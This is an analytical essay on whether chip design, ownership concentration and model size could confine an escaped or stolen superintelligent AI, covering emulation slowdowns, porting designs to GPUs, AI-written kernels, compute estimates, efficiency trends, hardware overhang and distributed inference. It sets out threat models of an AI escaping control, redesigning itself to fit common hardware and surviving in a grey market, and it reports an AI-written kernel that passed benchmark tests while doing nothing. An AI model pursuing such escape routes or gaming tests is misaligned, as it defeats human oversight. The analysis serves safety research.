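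### Which chips the world has

A narrow chip can't run other designs, but it doesn't stop them from running on other chips. A warehouse full of HC1s would be useless to an escaped system, but that offers no protection if the system can use GPUs elsewhere. Narrow chips would have to replace most of the general ones before the installed base became hard for such a system to use.

They are nowhere near doing so. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, counts chips by how many H100s would give the same computing power. Its summary *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) attributes more than 60% of the total to NVIDIA and most of the rest to Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's TPUs at the equivalent of almost 4 million H100s and Google's whole stock at about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world total, so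 TPUs make up about a fifth. That leaves less than 20% for chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei. All the chips counted here can run many different models.

These shares exclude Cerebras, Etched and Taalas because Epoch AI covers only NVIDIA, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. The three companies' combined share is almost certainly small. Etched reports about $1 billion in contracts, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

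Concentrated ownership of chips is a better reason than chip design to think a system could be confined. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the computing power in Epoch's data at the end of 2025. If all five kept a system off their machines, it would lose access to most of the world's computing power, whatever the system's design. But the remaining 29% consists largely of the same kinds of chips.

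Narrow chips could become much more common, especially for inference. Asianet Newsable's *AMD Buys Toronto AI Chip Startup Taalas* reports that NVIDIA bought assets from Groq in a $20 billion deal about seven months before AMD agreed to buy Taalas. These purchases make it less likely that specialised chips will stay in a few secret buildings, since both buyers make their money by selling chips widely. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, still expects GPUs to make up most of the market because they can run newly developed models. Her reason is sound, although she has a commercial interest in that forecast because AMD sells GPUs.

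Training gives companies another reason to keep general chips. Training changes every weight at every step, so a chip with fixed weights can't do it, and a chip built for one family of models can't train the next family. Any company that wants to develop new models has to keep a large stock of programmable accelerators, and somebody could try to run a new design on them.

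## Moving a differently built system onto existing chips

An ordinary chip can run any design, given enough time and memory. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine can imitate any other if given a description of it, and modern general-purpose chips can do the same. They can even imitate quantum computers, although every known method is impractically slow for some problems. The question is therefore how much slower a differently built system would run on a GPU than on the hardware made for it.

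How fast a system runs on a chip it wasn't built for depends partly on what the programmer chooses to copy. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gives the example of a laptop multiplying two numbers. It can multiply them directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes vastly longer. He also mentions the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, whose clock was 1,000 times faster. Rougher imitations had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, with a few patches.

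Someone who wants a system's abilities and doesn't mind slightly different outputs can save computation by leaving out some details of how the original chip behaves. But they need to know which details to leave out. A thief who has a copy of the weights but doesn't know how the design works might have to imitate the chip exactly.

### What sets the slowdown

Four properties of a program mostly determine how well it suits a GPU. The first is parallelism, the number of pieces the chip can work on at once. A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units, and any without a piece to work on are idle. The second is how regularly the program reads memory. GPU memory delivers neighbouring numbers in blocks, so a program that needs only one number from each block wastes most of the delivery. The third is how much arithmetic the program does on each byte it fetches. On an H100, it needs to do about 295 operations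 per byte to keep the units from waiting for memory. The fourth is the length of the serial chain, the steps that have to happen one after another.

Amdahl's law describes how the serial part limits the gain from extra chips. If a fraction *s* of a job has to run in sequence and *N* chips share the rest, the job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *N*).

If *s* is 1%, a thousand chips make the job 91 times faster and a million chips make it 100 times faster, so the extra 999,000 chips add only about 10% to the speed.

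The table compares two invented designs, neither of which is much like a current language model. The committee consists of 500 small networks that study the same 300 problems and vote on the answers. The searcher reads records from a huge store of facts, and each record determines which one it reads next.

| | Committee | Searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Parallelism | 500 networks, 300 problems each | One trail |
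| Memory access | Long runs of neighbouring weights | Unpredictable jumps |
| Arithmetic per byte fetched | 600 operations | About 0.16 operations |
| Serial chain | 20 layers, then a vote | Millions of steps |

The committee would suit a GPU very well. If each network has 100 million weights of one byte each, all 500 networks fit in 50 gigabytes. The GPU fetches each weight once and does one multiplication and one addition with it for each of the 300 problems, which gives 600 operations per byte. A specialised chip would gain little beyond the modest factors Galileo's designers found in simulations.

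The searcher would use a GPU very inefficiently. If each record is 64 bytes long, needs ten operations and takes half a microsecond to arrive from memory, the GPU completes two million steps, or 20 million operations, per second. It could do about a quadrillion operations per second, so it uses only one part in 50 million of its arithmetic capacity.

However, a special chip would also have to take the steps in order, so it would not be 50 million times faster. If it could fetch any record in five nanoseconds, it would be 100 times faster. The GPU could make up much of the difference in total output by following many trails at once. Following about 26,000 trails would use the full memory bandwidth of an H100, although each trail would still be slow. So even a design that leaves nearly all of a GPU's arithmetic capacity unused may be slowed by much less than the factor of a thousand that the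 confinement argument seems to need.

### The case for easy transfer

Byrnes now expects that large language models will never become superintelligent. He thinks researchers will eventually find a different kind of learning algorithm, more like the one in the human brain. He believes an AGI using it would need only about one consumer gaming GPU to think at human speed, and that such a GPU might even be enough to train it. He thinks a GPU would run the new algorithm well enough after some software work, though it wouldn't be the best possible chip for it. He expects researchers to do this work early, while the algorithm still seems unimportant, because few people would wait a year for a training run if a few months of programming could shorten it.

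Byrnes's estimate starts from the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If each passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals per second, and each signal counts as one arithmetic operation, the brain does at most 100 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming card can do 83 trillion. Byrnes considers the brain figure a generous upper bound. Programmers would implement the brain's learning method directly without simulating its nerve cells, and he guesses that this could reduce the computation needed by a factor of 100.

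Memory is the weaker part of the estimate. A synapse both stores information and computes with it, while a GPU has to fetch data from separate memory. A brain-like design could therefore do little arithmetic for each byte the GPU fetches. Byrnes originally answered that an adult brain stores only about 10 gigabytes, which the card could read 100 times per second. After a reader reminded him of people who have memorised thousands of books, he said he was more comfortable with a limit of 100 gigabytes, which is more than the card's memory holds.

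If every synapse needed its own one-byte number, the total would be 100 terabytes, which the card would take 100 seconds to read even if it had room. Byrnes lists this among the ways he could be wrong, but he worries most that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation and use brute force instead. He still gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 would be enough, assuming that people have had a few years to improve the algorithm.

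Training such a system could also take fairly little computing. A person takes about 20 years to become a competent engineer, so a machine that learned at the same rate would need about 20 years on one gaming PC. A thousand PCs could do the same training in about a week if the learning divided perfectly among them, though nobody knows whether it would.

One participant in the discussion of these ideas said that GPUs are efficient, yet flexible enough to explore new algorithms. Another expected almost any new design, even one that mixes neural networks with symbolic logic, to have a form that runs well on GPUs or TPUs, but said researchers would have to find that form first, which could take years if the original was very inefficient. On this view, special hardware would delay the system's spread but not prevent it.

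### Training that cannot be divided

In *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, the essayist Gwern guesses that a data centre built for today's methods stops benefiting from extra chips at around a million GPUs. He also considers a new method that makes training highly serial, in which case a few dozen GPUs, or perhaps a hundred, might do all the useful work. Adding more would slow training, because messages between chips take time. The rest of the data centre could run older models but would not help train the new one.

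The best hardware would then be whatever completes a single training step fastest, and Gwern suggests the wafer-sized chips made by Cerebras. In his example, such a chip takes one millisecond per step and an NVIDIA B200 GPU takes 50. A company with the fast chip would train its model in half a year, while a competitor with GPUs would need 25 years.

The factor of 50 is an assumption. The essay cites Cerebras marketing material in which a scientific calculation takes 28 microseconds per step on its chip and about 2,000 on a cluster of CPUs. It describes this as more than 200 times faster, but the figures give a factor of about 70, and the comparison is with CPUs rather than GPUs.

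The example also needs an extremely long serial chain. Half a year at one millisecond per step is about 16 billion steps, whereas current language models, according to the essay, train in hundreds of thousands of steps. If the new method needed 100 million steps, the competitor would finish in 58 days. Gwern himself gives the serial scenario a probability below 25%.

Gwern also expects a company that had trained a serial model to run it in its ordinary GPU data centre, so in this scenario only training would be confined to specialised hardware.

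### The dispute over sparse algorithms

A method that runs poorly on GPUs may run well on CPUs, which are even more common. Researchers at Rice University reported in 2019 that their method, SLIDE, trained a network 3.5 times faster on a 44-core CPU than ordinary training did on an NVIDIA V100 GPU. SLIDE uses a quick lookup to predict which few units of the network will respond strongly to an input, and computes only those. The researchers later worked with Intel to increase the speedup to as much as seven times. But the method depends on most units responding weakly to any given input, and few developers have adopted it.

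The result led to an argument about specialised chips. One participant pointed out that it compared a sparse method on a CPU with a dense method on a GPU, and expected a chip designed for the sparse method to be faster than either. This participant thought developers would use ordinary chips for an AGI only if they could get enough of them and didn't have the one or two years needed to make their own.

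Another participant replied that specialised chips gain little on programs full of decisions. Some cryptocurrencies deliberately use such calculations, and after more than five years and enormous financial incentives, the best specialised chips for them were typically only about three times faster than ordinary ones. At the other extreme, the participant thought moving video compression from a CPU to a specialised chip might give a 10,000-fold improvement. The first participant then explained that "much better" had meant as much as 10 times better.

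Cryptocurrency designers chose their calculations to frustrate chip makers, so those calculations are not typical. But they show that a design unsuited to GPUs may not need exotic hardware. A program that makes many unpredictable decisions often runs best on a CPU, and there are far more CPUs than AI accelerators.

### Designs that engineers have already moved

Recurrent networks used to be a clear example of a poor match for GPUs, because each step needs the result of the previous one. State-space models avoid much of this problem by restricting each step to multiplying the state by one number and adding another. Suppose one step multiplies by 0.5 and adds 3, and the next multiplies by 0.2 and adds 1. Together they multiply by 0.1 and add 1.6, whatever the starting state. A GPU can therefore combine steps 1 and 2 while it combines steps 3 and 4, then combine the results, and continue this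 way to get through 1,024 steps in 10 rounds.

Albert Gu and Tri Dao used this method in 2023 for Mamba, the best-known state-space model. They also wrote GPU code that keeps the state in the chip's fast memory, and reported that it ran 20 to 40 times faster than a standard implementation. But the method works only because the steps are simple. Older recurrent networks also apply a nonlinear function to the state at every step, and two such steps can't be combined into one of the same kind. Researchers had to change the design to make training parallel, so somebody with the finished weights of an older network could not use this method.

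Mixture-of-experts models needed less change. They route tokens to sub-networks unpredictably, but software can sort the tokens by destination first. Each sub-network then receives its tokens as one block, so the GPU can multiply matrices as usual.

Spiking networks are much less like current AI. They imitate the brain more closely by sending brief pulses at irregular times, and engineers have built special computers for them. James Knight and Thomas Nowotny reported in 2018 that one V100 GPU simulated a patch of brain tissue, with about 80,000 nerve cells and 300 million synapses, at nearly half real-time speed. This was faster than anyone had managed on SpiNNaker, a computer designed for such networks. Another group later got SpiNNaker to run the same model in real time, but that was only about twice as fast as the GPU, which was by then two years old.

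Companies also move complete models between different makers' chips. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on NVIDIA GPUs. In 2025, Huawei engineers reported that R1 produced 1,943 tokens per second on each of their Ascend 910C chips. DeepSeek had reported about 1,850 per GPU for its own service. Each company measured its own system, and the conditions differed, but the speeds are clearly of the same order of magnitude.

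Anthropic runs its Claude models on chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon. In September 2025 it disclosed that a mistake in setting up its Google TPU servers had made Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. This suggests that moving a model to different chips can introduce subtle faults. Somebody running stolen weights might find such faults hard to recognise without the original system to compare against. But these were conventional models on chips with matrix units, so the incident is only weak evidence about a radically different design.

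### AI systems that write code for chips

A new design needs new kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a chip. Writing fast kernels takes rare expertise, which is one reason moving a design to existing chips might take years. AI systems can now write kernels, and researchers have tested how well they do.

In *D2K-Bench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked five AI models to write kernels for 26 tasks on NVIDIA's B200 GPU. The models could test their code and revise it many times. They produced correct kernels in 93.1% of cases on their own, and in 98.5% when given an expert's explanation of a good design, without the expert's code. For GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the explanations raised the average speed-up over the benchmark's baseline from 1.69 to 2.49 times. An entirely new design might have no expert to explain it, and without explanations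 these models reached only about two thirds of the speed they reached with them.

Reported speed-ups can be misleading. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written kernels with PyTorch, the standard software library for AI. GPT-5.5's kernels appeared to be 1.43 times as fast under the usual test. When the researchers let PyTorch use the GPU's matrix units and added hidden correctness checks, the figure fell to 0.88. One kernel that was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero returned its input unchanged. The test inputs contained no negative numbers, so the kernel passed and was credited with a 374-fold speed-up.

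The models in that test had to write each kernel without running it, so systems that can revise their work should do better. The result of 0.88 falls short of PyTorch, but a thief who wants to run a stolen system would hardly care about a loss of 12%.

Performance on less common chips is more relevant to the confinement argument. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) sets the same 110 tasks on hardware from six makers, using a programming language that works on all six platforms. The table shows two of the AI systems tested. Speed is relative to each platform's own library and counts only the tasks the system solved. Two of the makers are anonymous.

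| Platform | Claude Code with Opus 4.6: correct | Speed | AutoKernel with GLM-5.0: correct | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 92% | 0.86 | 87% | 1.00 |
| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80 | 56% | 1.01 |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87 | 64% | 0.99 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% | 0.83 | 25% | 1.01 |
| Platform A | 89% | 0.18 | 53% | 0.82 |
| Platform B | 96% | 0.89 | 59% | 1.00 |

AutoKernel did much worse on other platforms than on NVIDIA. Claude Code stayed fairly accurate on all of them but wrote very slow code for Platform A. Some failures came from the platforms' software, which crashed or rejected ordinary combinations of number types. Claude Code also needed 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens on the other platforms as on NVIDIA. But its most expensive run, on Platform A, took 18 hours, and the researchers spent only about $20,000 on AI models for the whole study.

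Specialised operations were harder. The researchers also tested 50 operations from vLLM, a program for running language models, on an NVIDIA GPU. Four combinations of AI model and coding tool all failed on 13 of them, including some that mixture-of-experts models use. A high average success rate is not enough, because a system can't run properly if one essential kernel is missing.

Language models have had mixed results writing kernels for Huawei's chips. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) tested seven models on GPUs, TPUs and Huawei chips. Their performance varied substantially between platforms, although prompts suited to the type of operation helped considerably. *CANN Bench* (2026) describes a later method, EvoKernel, that raised the share of correct kernels from 11% to 83% by letting a model learn from its earlier attempts. In *AscendGYM* (2026), AI agents tried to improve working kernels for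 Huawei's chips, and about 70% of the combinations tested gave a speedup of less than 1.2 times.

Some first versions can be improved far more. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists kernels that run between 409 and 1,958 times faster than a plain PyTorch version on the same workloads. Gains that large probably mean the plain version was very inefficient. So if a new design first runs a thousand times too slowly on a GPU, the cause may be the software rather than the chip.

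These tests mostly measure whether an AI system can write fast code for an already defined operation, not whether it could reformulate a design that suits GPUs badly, as researchers did with recurrent networks. Reformulating a design is harder, and a superintelligent system might be much better at it than the systems tested.

### Could the system redesign itself?

One participant in the 2023 discussion of irregular sparsity thought an AGI could design a successor to run on a gaming card. The participant expected humans to build the first AGI in a rush, without a theory of how to do it well, and thought the AGI could then spend the equivalent of centuries of human thought on such a theory.

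A successor could run elsewhere even if the original system never escaped, because somebody could take the successor's design, or the theory behind it, outside as ordinary text. The participant therefore thought confining an AGI would achieve little if it was still free to do this kind of research.

The defender of confinement objected that optimisation has limits. The defender supposed that a machine equivalent to a human brain needed 800 H100s, mainly for their memory, and asked whether anything could shrink it to fit on one RTX 2070, an NVIDIA gaming card. They calculated that this would require cutting its arithmetic by a factor of 5,300 and its memory by a factor of 8,000.

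The arithmetic figure is wrong because it uses 80 H100s instead of 800. At the defender's rates of 3,958 trillion operations per second for each H100 and 60 trillion for the RTX 2070, 800 H100s can do about 53,000 times as many operations per second as the RTX 2070. The H100 rate assumes structured sparsity, which the RTX 2070 doesn't support, and without it the ratio is about 26,000. The memory figure is correct, since 800 H100s have 64,000 gigabytes and the RTX 2070 has eight.

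Known methods would cover only part of this gap. The defender thought that a tenfold gain from sparsity, together with less precise numbers, might save a factor of about 100. That would leave a factor of 80 in memory and about 500 in arithmetic. A slower system could close some of the rest. The defender accepted that a machine might store hundreds of terabytes of specialised models on a large disk and load each one as needed. At five gigabytes per second, filling the card's memory would take under two seconds. This might be fast enough for writing a business plan, but the defender doubted that it could control a robot in real time.

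The defender argued that progress runs out and gave the example of steam engines, saying their efficiency rose from 0.5% to 91%. The second figure is too high, because steam power stations turn less than half of their heat into electricity, but efficiency still improved roughly a hundredfold. The other participant replied that physics sets a known limit for engines and that nobody has a similar theory for intelligence. To show how much designs can differ, the participant said that networks with 50 million weights play Go well, while language models with 400 billion are still flawed imitations of people who play about as well as those networks. The language models are 8,000 times larger, but Go is a single game with fixed rules.

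Information theory limits how many incompressible facts a system can store in a given amount of memory, but the system could look many of them up elsewhere, and nobody knows how many it would need to hold at once. Limits on computation are much harder to prove. Mathematicians don't know the fastest possible method even for matrix multiplication. The ordinary way of multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps. The best known method takes about *n*^2.37, but it is faster only for matrices too large to occur in practice. Nobody has ruled out a method that takes barely more than *n*² steps, roughly the number needed just to read the matrices. General intelligence, unlike matrix multiplication, has no exact definition, so mathematicians can't yet state precisely what a proof of its minimum hardware would have to show.

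## How large the system would be and how fast that size shrinks

A system's size can confine it only while few owners have enough hardware to run it, so the argument depends on how much hardware the system needs and how much exists. Nobody can calculate the minimum it needs, and estimates of what would be enough differ by several powers of ten.

### Estimates from the brain

The brain is the only working example of human-level intelligence. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He found it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10%.

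An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so Carlsmith's plausible range runs from 0.01 to 100 H100s. His figure of 10²¹ equals a million H100s.

The range comes mainly from counting signals, as Byrnes's estimate does. Carlsmith uses the same rate per synapse, partly because much more frequent signals would use more energy than the brain has, but he allows for up to ten times as many synapses. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. In the simplest model, each signal takes one addition, because it raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving cell by a set amount. The upper part of the range allows for learning and more complicated synapses. One researcher he cites allots at least 40 operations to each signal.

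Carlsmith compares his method to studying an old bridge to find out how many bricks a new one needs. That number may be higher than necessary, since a better design might use fewer.

The weakest assumption is that memory is plentiful. At one byte per synapse, Carlsmith's synapse count would fill the memory of 1,250 to 12,500 H100s, while Byrnes's limit of 100 gigabytes would fit on two. A program equivalent to the brain might therefore need one H100 for its arithmetic and thousands for its memory, depending on how much of the information in synapses it has to keep.

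Carlsmith also counts no computation for synapses while they receive no signal. A program that updated every synapse each millisecond would do 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second and need at least 100 to 1,000 H100s.

All these figures are for matching a person. The brain offers little evidence about what it would take to outperform the best people at nearly everything.

### How much efficiency is left to gain

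Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI on LessWrong, argues that the brain is close to the physical limits on energy efficiency and that chips are approaching them. Unless software and hardware both improve a great deal, he expects a system much smarter than people to need enormous amounts of computation and energy. An opponent replied that even needing ten power plants' worth of energy would not be the main obstacle, because better algorithms and the supply of GPUs matter more.

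Cannell's numbers give little support to the confinement argument for a human-level system. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ simple operations per second, a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure, and gives no range. He points out that an NVIDIA A100 GPU can do ten times as many on 250 watts. Another participant, who used Carlsmith's figure and assumed much less efficient chips, had arrived at 200 kilowatts, 800 times the power of one A100.

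Cannell's argument is weak where it moves from hardware to software. Even if no chip could do an operation for less energy than the brain, a better algorithm might need fewer operations. Cannell accepted that the main disagreement is about how much more efficient software could become.

### Scaling up current models

A model with a trillion one-byte weights fills the memory of 13 H100s. Suppose a superintelligent system were the same kind of model, trained with 10,000 times as much computing power. If its developers enlarged the model and its training text in equal proportion, it would have 100 times as many weights and fill 1,250 H100s. The same calculation starting from NVIDIA's example of a model with 10 trillion weights gives 12,500. If better training made a larger model unnecessary, 13 might be enough, so the estimates span a factor of about 1,000.

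This estimate assumes that scaling up current systems would produce superintelligence, but nobody knows whether it would or how much scaling it would take. The number of weights also only partly determines how much hardware a system needs. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, do better partly by spending more computation on each question. A system of modest size might therefore fit on a few chips but need many more to think quickly.

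### How much hardware exists

The smallest useful amount of hardware is enough to hold one copy of the system. The table gives the memory of three common kinds of hardware and the largest model each could hold. The actual limits are slightly lower, because some memory is needed for the conversation. The figure for the gaming card comes from AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers.

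| Hardware | Memory | Weights at one byte each | Weights at half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 gigabytes | 32 billion | 64 billion |
| Server with eight H100s | 640 gigabytes | 640 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| Rack of 72 Rubin GPUs | 20.7 terabytes | 20.7 trillion | 41 trillion |

One rack could hold NVIDIA's 10-trillion-weight example twice over. A brain-like system with one byte per synapse would need between 5 and 49 racks.

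Epoch AI's H100-equivalents compare chips by their peak 8-bit arithmetic, so a chip with 2.3 times the peak of an H100 counts as 2.3. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate of more than 15 million worldwide. Epoch AI's later figures for Google's stock and share of the world total imply about 20 million at the end of 2025.

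The total has grown since then. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were new that year. It also finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024. If that growth continues through 2026, the year would add about 33 million, bringing the total to a little over 50 million by the end of the year.

Most of the underlying estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. They cover only dedicated AI chips, including some that buyers have not yet installed. Measuring capacity in arithmetic operations also probably understates how fast the capacity to run models is growing. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, grew 4.6 times in a year while computing capacity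 grew 2.6 times.

A system that needed 10,000 H100s would use 0.05% of the stock of chips at the end of 2025. The 29% of that stock held outside the five largest companies came to almost 6 million H100-equivalents, enough for nearly 600 such systems if the chips were in large enough groups.

### How fast the need falls

The amount of hardware needed for a given level of ability falls every year, but researchers disagree about how fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 per year for leading models. Part of this fall comes from market forces and cheaper hardware, so the number of chips needed has probably fallen more slowly than the price.

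Other estimates measure training compute. Epoch AI compared the abilities of leading models with the compute used to train them, and found that reaching the same ability takes about six times less compute each year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* suggests a rate ten times higher. Over two years, the first rate would cut the compute needed by a factor of 36, and the second by a factor of 3,600.

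Some of the disagreement probably comes from measuring different things. Catch-up progress measures the resources later developers need to match an existing ability. Their job is easier because they can copy published methods and train small models on a large model's answers. According to one comment on the 60× estimate, training compute used to be a good measure of cost but has become a worse one because reasoning models use so much computation at inference.

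If developers shrink the model and its training text in equal proportion, each shrinks by the square root of the saving in training compute. A sixfold yearly saving therefore makes the model only about 2.4 times smaller each year, and a 60-fold saving would make it about 7.7 times smaller. Developers who want to use less compute running the model can train an even smaller one on more text than usual, though this takes more training compute.

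### Frontier abilities on a gaming card

A more direct measure is how long the best available performance takes to reach hardware that people have at home. Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, a graphics card that cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, for example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, which has 32 billion weights, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier.

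The same data also give a rough check on model size. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion weights, a figure OpenAI has not confirmed. A year after GPT-4's June 2023 version, Google released Gemma 2 with 27 billion weights. It scored 36% on GPQA Diamond against GPT-4's 31%, and was slightly ahead on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If the figure for GPT-4 is right, the number of weights needed for those scores fell by a factor of 67 in a year. This is only one pair of models, and GPT-4 may have been much larger than it needed to be.

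A small model that matches a large one's benchmark score may still be less capable. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to have tuned them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Its data include small models that match a larger one on one measure but fall well short on another.

| Model | Weights | GPQA Diamond | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
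| Tencent Hunyuan 7B (August 2025) | 7.5 billion | 60% | 58% on MMLU-Pro |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | undisclosed | 60% | 77% on MMLU-Pro |
| Microsoft Phi-3 Medium (April 2024) | 14 billion | 33% | 1,201 on LMArena |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1.8 trillion, unconfirmed | 31% | 1,275 on LMArena |

MMLU-Pro tests knowledge across many subjects, and small models can store fewer facts. They can compensate on science questions by reasoning at length, but reasoning helps less when a question depends on a fact they never learned. Short test questions are also weak evidence of whether a model can manage a project lasting weeks, which a superintelligent system would presumably have to do.

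Epoch AI's data end in August 2025. In a 2026 talk summarised by AI Engineer, Ahmad Osman predicted that in about 18 months a model running on a single RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, one of the largest open models. He called this estimate conservative, but it is longer than the lag Epoch AI reported. The best open models also trail the best closed ones, by a gap that Epoch AI put at six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026.

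Even a three-year lag would be short for anyone relying on size as a safeguard. However, these measurements come from models that fit on a few dozen chips at most, so they are weaker evidence about a system that needed thousands.

### From 10,000 chips to ten

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a superintelligent system needs 10,000 H100s. If the need falls by a factor *r* each year, the time until it fits on *N* chips is

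log(10,000 / *N*) / log(*r*) years.

| End of year | H100s needed if the need falls 3 times a year | H100s needed if it falls 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2027 | 3,333 | 1,000 |
| 2028 | 1,111 | 100 |
| 2029 | 370 | 10 |
| 2030 | 123 | 1 |
| 2031 | 41 | – |
| 2032 | 14 | – |
| 2033 | 5 | – |

At the slower rate, the system fits on 100 H100s in 2031 and on ten in 2033. At the faster rate, it reaches those sizes at the end of 2028 and the end of 2029. Ten H100s is little more than one server, a size that one participant in the 2023 discussion thought easy to hide.

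The table assumes that the fall continues at a steady rate for years, and that the memory and arithmetic a system needs fall together. Neither is certain, because a system has to store some facts that it can't compress. But a superintelligent system might speed up the fall by redesigning itself.

Meanwhile, the newest systems may keep growing. The largest AI data centre had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest centre has doubled every seven months. If developers use this capacity to build larger models, the best system at any time could remain too large for most hardware owners to run, even as the abilities of older systems spread.

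Suppose the number of H100s needed to run the newest system triples each year, while the number needed for any fixed level of ability falls to a third each year. The 2026 system would need 10,000 H100s at first and take 4.2 years to fit on 100. The 2027 system would need 30,000 at first and take 5.2 years, so it would fit on 100 chips two years after the 2026 system did. Someone with 100 chips would fall further behind the newest systems, because each year of progress would take two years to reach them.

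This barrier would stop the newest abilities from spreading, but not older ones. If the 2026 system could already cause a catastrophe, it would still be able to in 2031, even though a better system existed by then.

However, the better system might help defend against it. One participant in an online discussion of escape thought that occasional escapes would be tolerable if both the escaped systems were only slightly more efficient than the ones people controlled and people kept most of the hardware. In that scenario, people would hunt down the escaped systems that caused trouble, and others would survive by selling their services in a grey market. This depends on people keeping control of the larger and more capable systems, which is at least as hard as controlling the smaller ones.

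### Hardware overhang

A system could also spread more suddenly if far more hardware exists than it needs, a situation called a hardware overhang. If somebody discovered an algorithm that needed 1,000 H100s per copy, a world with 10,000 H100s could run ten copies. A world with 20 million could run 20,000, perhaps within days if the owners agreed or had poor security.

Some people have argued that AI companies should advance quickly to keep this overhang small. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarises this argument before rejecting it. On this view, if the smartest AI always needed a large share of the world's computing power, no single breakthrough could suddenly produce thousands of powerful, fast-thinking copies. Abilities would rise more gradually,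 giving society time to adapt. According to the page, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave this in 2023 as a reason for moving fast.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that intelligence probably has thresholds. An AI that occupied much of the world's hardware might be just clever enough to discover better algorithms and chips, and a thousand faster successors could soon follow. They see plenty of room for improvement, because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. The comparison shows that greater efficiency is possible, but is weaker evidence that an AI would find it quickly. An AI that needed most of the world's chips to think would also have few left for experiments.

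Their other point about hardware is harder to answer. Training takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the chips that trained a system could run many copies as soon as training ended. Chips that processed NVIDIA's 100 trillion training tokens in a month could in principle generate three times as many in the same time, or about 115 million per second, enough for more than a million copies at 100 tokens per second each. Even if inference used the chips' arithmetic capacity only a tenth as efficiently, they could run over 100,000 copies. A company that raced to use every available chip for training would therefore create an overhang itself.

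Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that gradual progress would solve the main problem. In their view, developers grow AIs without knowing how to make them care about what people want, and they won't learn how by growing smarter ones sooner.

Companies buy more chips when better models bring in more money, but the case for racing also assumes that the supply of chips doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Altman went on to build far more computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of the world's stock, and divided them between research and serving its users, so the smartest AIs were far from using all the world's hardware.

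The argument for racing is right that pausing only AI research would create a problem. If factories kept tripling the stock of chips every year, a two-year pause would end with nine times as much hardware ready for the next breakthrough. Also limiting chip production would avoid most of this increase, but existing chips would remain.

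## Running one system across slow links

Many of the world's accelerators are in groups too small to hold a very large model. Their owners could still run such a model together if the parts of a single replica exchange little enough data and don't have to wait for each other too often.

### What crosses the link for each token

The amount of data depends mainly on how engineers divide the model. In pipeline parallelism, each site passes on one activation vector per token, which is the list of numbers its last layer produces. The bandwidth of the link then limits the output of the whole pipeline:

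tokens per second ≤ bandwidth / (vector length × bytes per number)

OpenAI's GPT-3 uses vectors of 12,288 numbers, which take about 25 kilobytes at two bytes per number. A home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second could send about 100 of these vectors per second, and a one-gigabit connection about 5,000. These totals cover all the separate texts the model is writing at once. Adding more sites doesn't lower the limit if each has its own connection, because every boundary between sites carries one vector per token.

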